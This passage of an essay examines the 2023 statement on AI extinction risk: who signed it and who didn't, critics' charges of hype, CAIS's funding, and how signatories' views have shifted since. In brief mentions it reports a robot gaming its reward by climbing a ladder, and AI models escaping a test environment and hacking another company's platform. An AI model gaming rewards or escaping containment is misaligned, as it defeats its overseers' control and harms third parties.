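The comparison with aircraft works if AI developers can learn from failures. Krueger had argued in New Scientist that no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would break free. If he is right, developers might have no chance to learn from the first serious failure. LeCun assumed that developers would see the danger in time and stop. Hendrycks doubted that they would stop, because companies and countries in a race have a reason to continue. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much warning people would get and whether they would act on it than about whether machines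 will one day be smarter than people.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and taught machine learning to a huge audience online, was less scornful. One LessWrong commenter, who had learned almost everything he knew about machine learning from Ng, called Ng's the most important name missing from the list. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers the week after the release, Ng (2023) wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He recognised the risks of bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power, but thought the benefits to health care, education and road safety far outweighed them.

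He also worried that regulators would neglect data privacy, transparency and competition law while they worked on preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, which no nuclear power had publicly considered allowing. He thought the fear resembled earlier panics over new technologies, such as the car, although he conceded that this one had the support of prominent scientists.

Ng cited Chris Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, for the view that a "large, quiet majority" in AI builds useful software and does not share the fear of extinction. Hendrycks had told Roose nearly the opposite, that many people in the field were privately worried. Both claims were about people who had not spoken publicly, and neither came with a count. Ng also said he had an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and was arranging to talk to people who could explain how AI might cause extinction,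 since the statement does not explain this.

Meta's leaders did not sign either, and CAIS pointed this out in its press release, right after naming the companies whose executives had signed. The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted that Meta favoured open-source AI and had made the powerful LLaMA models, but reported no explanation from the company. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered whether Meta had barred its staff from signing or CAIS had no contacts there. A ban looks unlikely, at least later on, because two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science, had joined the list by October 2024. LeCun's opinions may have reflected the company's, but he was speaking for himself in Paris.

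### Absentees whose reasons are unknown

Elon Musk is not on the list either, although he thought AI could be dangerous. He had signed the pause letter in March, and Taylor quoted him as saying there was a chance AI would "go Terminator". Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that CAIS had failed to reach him, that he had been too busy, or that CAIS had not asked him because he was so controversial. Musk does not seem to have explained his absence, and CAIS does not seem to have said whether it asked him.

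The Decoder noted that Gary Marcus was missing too, two weeks after he had urged the Senate to regulate AI. His name had still not appeared by October 2024, and neither had that of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the subject known, though his Oxford colleague Toby Ord signed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is not on the list either, although eight days before the release he had put his name to a post about existential risk with Altman and Sutskever, who both signed. Nobody from Apple, Amazon or the chipmaker Nvidia seems to have signed.

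Any of these people might have refused, missed an email or never received one.

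## What did the signatories mean, and why did company heads sign?

### What different signatories believed

Two days after the release, Schneier explained why he regretted signing. He saw AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had understood the statement to mean this. Spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics seemed to him "a really low bar". He did not think that AI posed a risk of human extinction, and the headlines about extinction in the New York Times and on the BBC surprised him. He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction" instead of the comparisons.

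The wording makes his mistake easier to understand. The phrase "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that the risk exists, and the rest of the sentence is about priority, so a reader who is thinking about priorities can agree and hardly notice the assumption.

The press release's headline was harder to misread, but it overstated what people had signed. Further down, the Center for AI Safety quoted Hendrycks, who stayed closer to the statement's wording and asked for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into nuclear risk. Schneier thought he was signing something very similar.

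Other signatories did believe in the danger but disagreed about where it would come from. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave his reasons in an article for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reprinted as the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023). He accepted that a superintelligence might one day compete with humans for resources, but he thought existing AI was the more pressing worry because it has no real understanding. He argued that such a system could make a lethal mistake without understanding life or death, and that people might not notice in time. People could also use it to inflame hatred, or build it into autonomous weapons. Hendrycks, by contrast, had told O'Brien that the worry was about future systems, not the ones then in use.

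Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics and AI safety laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, saw present and future harms as part of one spectrum. In NPR's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*, he describes a robot that earns a reward for every inch it gets off the ground. Its owner wants it to jump, but it fetches a ladder and climbs. A weapon system that followed its instructions as literally could do far more damage. Niekum also mentioned facial recognition, which is less accurate on Black people and has led to false arrests. He signed because he thought safety research had fallen far behind research on making AI more capable, and needed time and money to catch up.

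In March, the blog Astral Codex Ten (2023) collected estimates of the risk from people who took it seriously. They ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, through about 30% for the average person working on AI alignment, to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. The statement did not exist yet, so these people were not a sample of its signatories, but anyone in that range could have signed it without contradiction.

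Aaronson, who was spending the year at OpenAI working on safety, had written that he might accept a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger from AI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he then gave an actual estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would "play a central causal role in the extinction of humanity". He thought the race was at least as likely to play such a role in saving humanity. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind in the coming century much higher, and he expected AI to have some part in it, simply because AI would by then have a part in everything.

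### Whether nearer harms should come first

Schneier endorsed part of a critique published on the day of the statement's release. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They asked whether the signatories believed that existing AI systems, or their immediate successors, might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the company heads should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and researchers should stop trying to make these systems safe and call for their elimination.

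They suspected that most signatories really thought runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. In that case, they argued, more urgent risks should get more weight. They said AI was already causing harm, was sure to worsen inequality, and would undermine freedom in the hands of power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies. They also thought a "rogue human" with AI's help was likely to do terrible damage long before a rogue AI could. And they asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted godlike AI to be built at all.

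Their argument overlooks a position that many signatories may have held. A danger twenty years away can still be urgent if preparing for it takes twenty years. Governments plan for pandemics before they begin for the same reason. But Lazar and his co-authors had a good reply: if a society won't do the hard work on present risks, there is little reason to be confident that it will manage future ones. Their point about rogue humans is a weaker objection to the statement, because "extinction from AI" can include people using AI to kill everyone.

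CAIS went further than Hendrycks's answer that society could deal with both, and argued that some solutions would help with several risks at once. About a week after the release it published the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, which backed three ideas from people concerned with the harms of existing AI:

- **Legal liability.** The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wanted to stop developers of general-purpose AI from using a standard disclaimer to pass all responsibility to the businesses that use their models.
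- **Regulation during development.** The same institute wanted regulators to examine the training data and design of a model, as well as its uses. CAIS hoped that this would also slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research".
- **Human oversight.** The European Union's draft AI Act would require that a person could override the decisions of high-risk systems. CAIS thought this could limit algorithmic bias and also help people to disable a hazardous system in time.

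This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the two causes need conflicting policies. It is less convincing on attention, because a newspaper or a minister can take up only so many subjects in a week. *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that the focus on extinction had crowded out current harms. But Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) still held that more urgent harms should come first, especially because researchers have limited resources.

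### Publicity, regulation or sincere concern?

Lazar and his co-authors also distrusted the company heads, who they thought wanted to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". Many critics went further and called the statement advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated its columnist Brian Merchant's argument from March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" suited the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. Emily Bender made the same point to Wong (2023) in The Atlantic's *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, saying "It makes the product seem more powerful". Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru founded, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI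 doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought that the companies were bluffing, but that most of the signatories "mean well".

Talk of extinction was probably not a general marketing strategy, because much of the industry did not join in. Nadella, Pichai and Meta's leaders did not sign, and nobody from Nvidia or Amazon seems to have done so. The following month, Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called the debate about extinction "an absurd use of our time". *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, another forum post, argues that most major technology executives play the risk down. A few companies could still have found the publicity useful.

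Altman had also given such warnings years before ChatGPT existed. The remark that Blumenthal quoted to him in the Senate dates from 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI. In June that year he said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* quotes the June remark but concedes that he was probably joking. So he did not invent the fear to promote ChatGPT. But the June remark also shows that he already saw both danger and business opportunity in AI, and his views in 2015 don't establish why he signed the statement eight years later.

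There is more evidence for the charge that Altman wanted to shape regulation. Wong reported that days after asking the Senate for regulation, Altman told journalists in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if the bloc's AI law was too strict. After a backlash, he said the company had no plans to leave. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Wong that the companies would "shape, hollow out, and effectively sabotage" any new agency they helped to create. Another critic pointed out in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) that OpenAI was lobbying for work on risks instead of a pause that would halt its own progress.

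OpenAI's later conduct supports the critics. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column from spring 2026, the company lobbied against a California bill on safety standards for the most advanced AI and tried to weaken the European law. It also backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded it from liability for serious harm in many cases. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, but the campaigns were public, so others could check these claims. The campaigns show that OpenAI wanted to limit what regulators could do to it, but they are weaker evidence about Hassabis and Amodei, who ran other companies.

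Bender put Goudarzi's objection more bluntly, asking, "If you think this is so dangerous, why are you still building it?" One possible answer is competition. Suppose the head of a company thinks that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone if his company builds it first, and a 20% chance if a less careful rival does. If he expects the rival to carry on regardless, he will conclude that stopping would double the danger. He can then keep building and sincerely sign a warning, hoping for rules that bind everyone. This reasoning is very convenient for him, and his rivals can reason the same way about him.

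Marketing can't explain the statement as a whole, because the academics Bengio, Russell, Niekum and Yi Zeng signed it and had no chatbot to sell. Bengio told Wong that AI might cause a catastrophe either by itself or in human hands, and that "we may have one chance, and that's it". But we can't infer much about Altman's sincerity from Bengio's, or from the expertise of nuclear and pandemic specialists, who disagreed among themselves. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist quoted by Salon, called the claim about extinction "BS" and said that global warming and nuclear weapons were the real risks.

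In the newsletter that announced the company heads' signatures, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) criticised Nadella for celebrating a race in AI. It also noted that OpenAI had released plugins, which let ChatGPT send emails and make purchases, only days after the head of OpenAI's alignment team had warned against rushing to connect such models to everything. This criticism makes it unlikely that CAIS was a front for OpenAI.

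Altman, at least, probably signed out of both sincere concern and self-interest. The company heads gave up very little by signing, so the signatures alone can't show which motive mattered more.

### Who paid for CAIS?

The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz complained that CAIS's funding was opaque. He speculated that the media campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times. CAIS did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about its funding.

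Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was a major backer of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists a grant of $5.16 million from November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* lists $1.43 million from February 2023, mainly for philosophers to study AI safety, and its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists just over $4 million from April, the month before the statement. The three grants total about $10.6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* lists a final $1.87 million, given after the statement to keep CAIS running for roughly a year.

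The other large sum came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. It had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS that year. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported this in October 2023, when the bankrupt company asked a court to help it find out more about the payments. Kantrowitz therefore had some reason to call the funding opaque in May.

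None of these records shows an AI company paying for the statement. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles tax filings, lists $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit, but for 2024, the year after the statement. The funding did have a tie to the industry, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Still, Open Philanthropy gave the money to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, which was CAIS's declared purpose. The grants are a reason to expect CAIS to take extinction seriously, but they aren't evidence that companies directed its campaign.

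### What the signatories say now

Krueger now goes much further than the statement. In a January essay, Krueger (2026) wrote that AI would surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless the world changed course, and that extinction "could be more likely than not". He calls reducing the risk "an overriding priority", not one among several, and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems. Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, reports Krueger's suggestion that the surest way to stop the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips.

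Hinton remains worried too. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives his odds of a catastrophe from AI as 10% to 20%, while the blog post *On AI Doom* puts his personal estimate at 50%. Aaronson has grown more worried. After reading Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger, he admitted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he had failed to see as far ahead as they had, and wrote that "the least I can do is update".

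In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released another short text, the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, whose companies would have had to stop, were not among the signatories when it came out. They may have thought a ban was unworkable, but their absence fits Meyer's suspicion that the 2023 statement appealed to them because it demanded so little.

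Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 amid disputes over how much priority to give safety. He then founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence, so he is still trying to build the technology whose dangers he warned about.

Altman has become more ambivalent in public. In spring 2026, after a man threw a firebomb at his house, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer found that request hard to accept from someone who had spent a decade warning about AI. Amodei has not softened his warnings. He wrote in a long essay in January 2026 that "humanity needs to wake up", and *On AI Doom* reports that he puts the chance of a "really, really bad outcome" at 25%, though such an outcome could include disasters short of human extinction.

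Some people inside the companies now want to slow down. In July 2026, according to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. They included OpenAI's current chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment. Such events have made the 2023 critics' confidence look dated. Whittaker had told Wong that there were no "fundamental step changes" in how AI systems worked. But according to the subtitle of Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), the industry's apocalyptic voices had become "harder to dismiss".

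Opponents of the companies have begun to use such warnings against them. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July escape, in which AI agents hacked into another company's platform. The groups also rely on the companies' acknowledgments that their technology could someday destroy humanity, according to Swenson's Associated Press report, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

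The 2023 statement would support that argument well against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. It would be less useful against Meta and SpaceX, because Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk didn't sign. Public Citizen, one of the groups that sued, has also accused the industry of hypocrisy for warning of dire threats after years of fighting regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. If the company heads hoped the warning would be good publicity, they took a bigger legal risk than their critics noticed.
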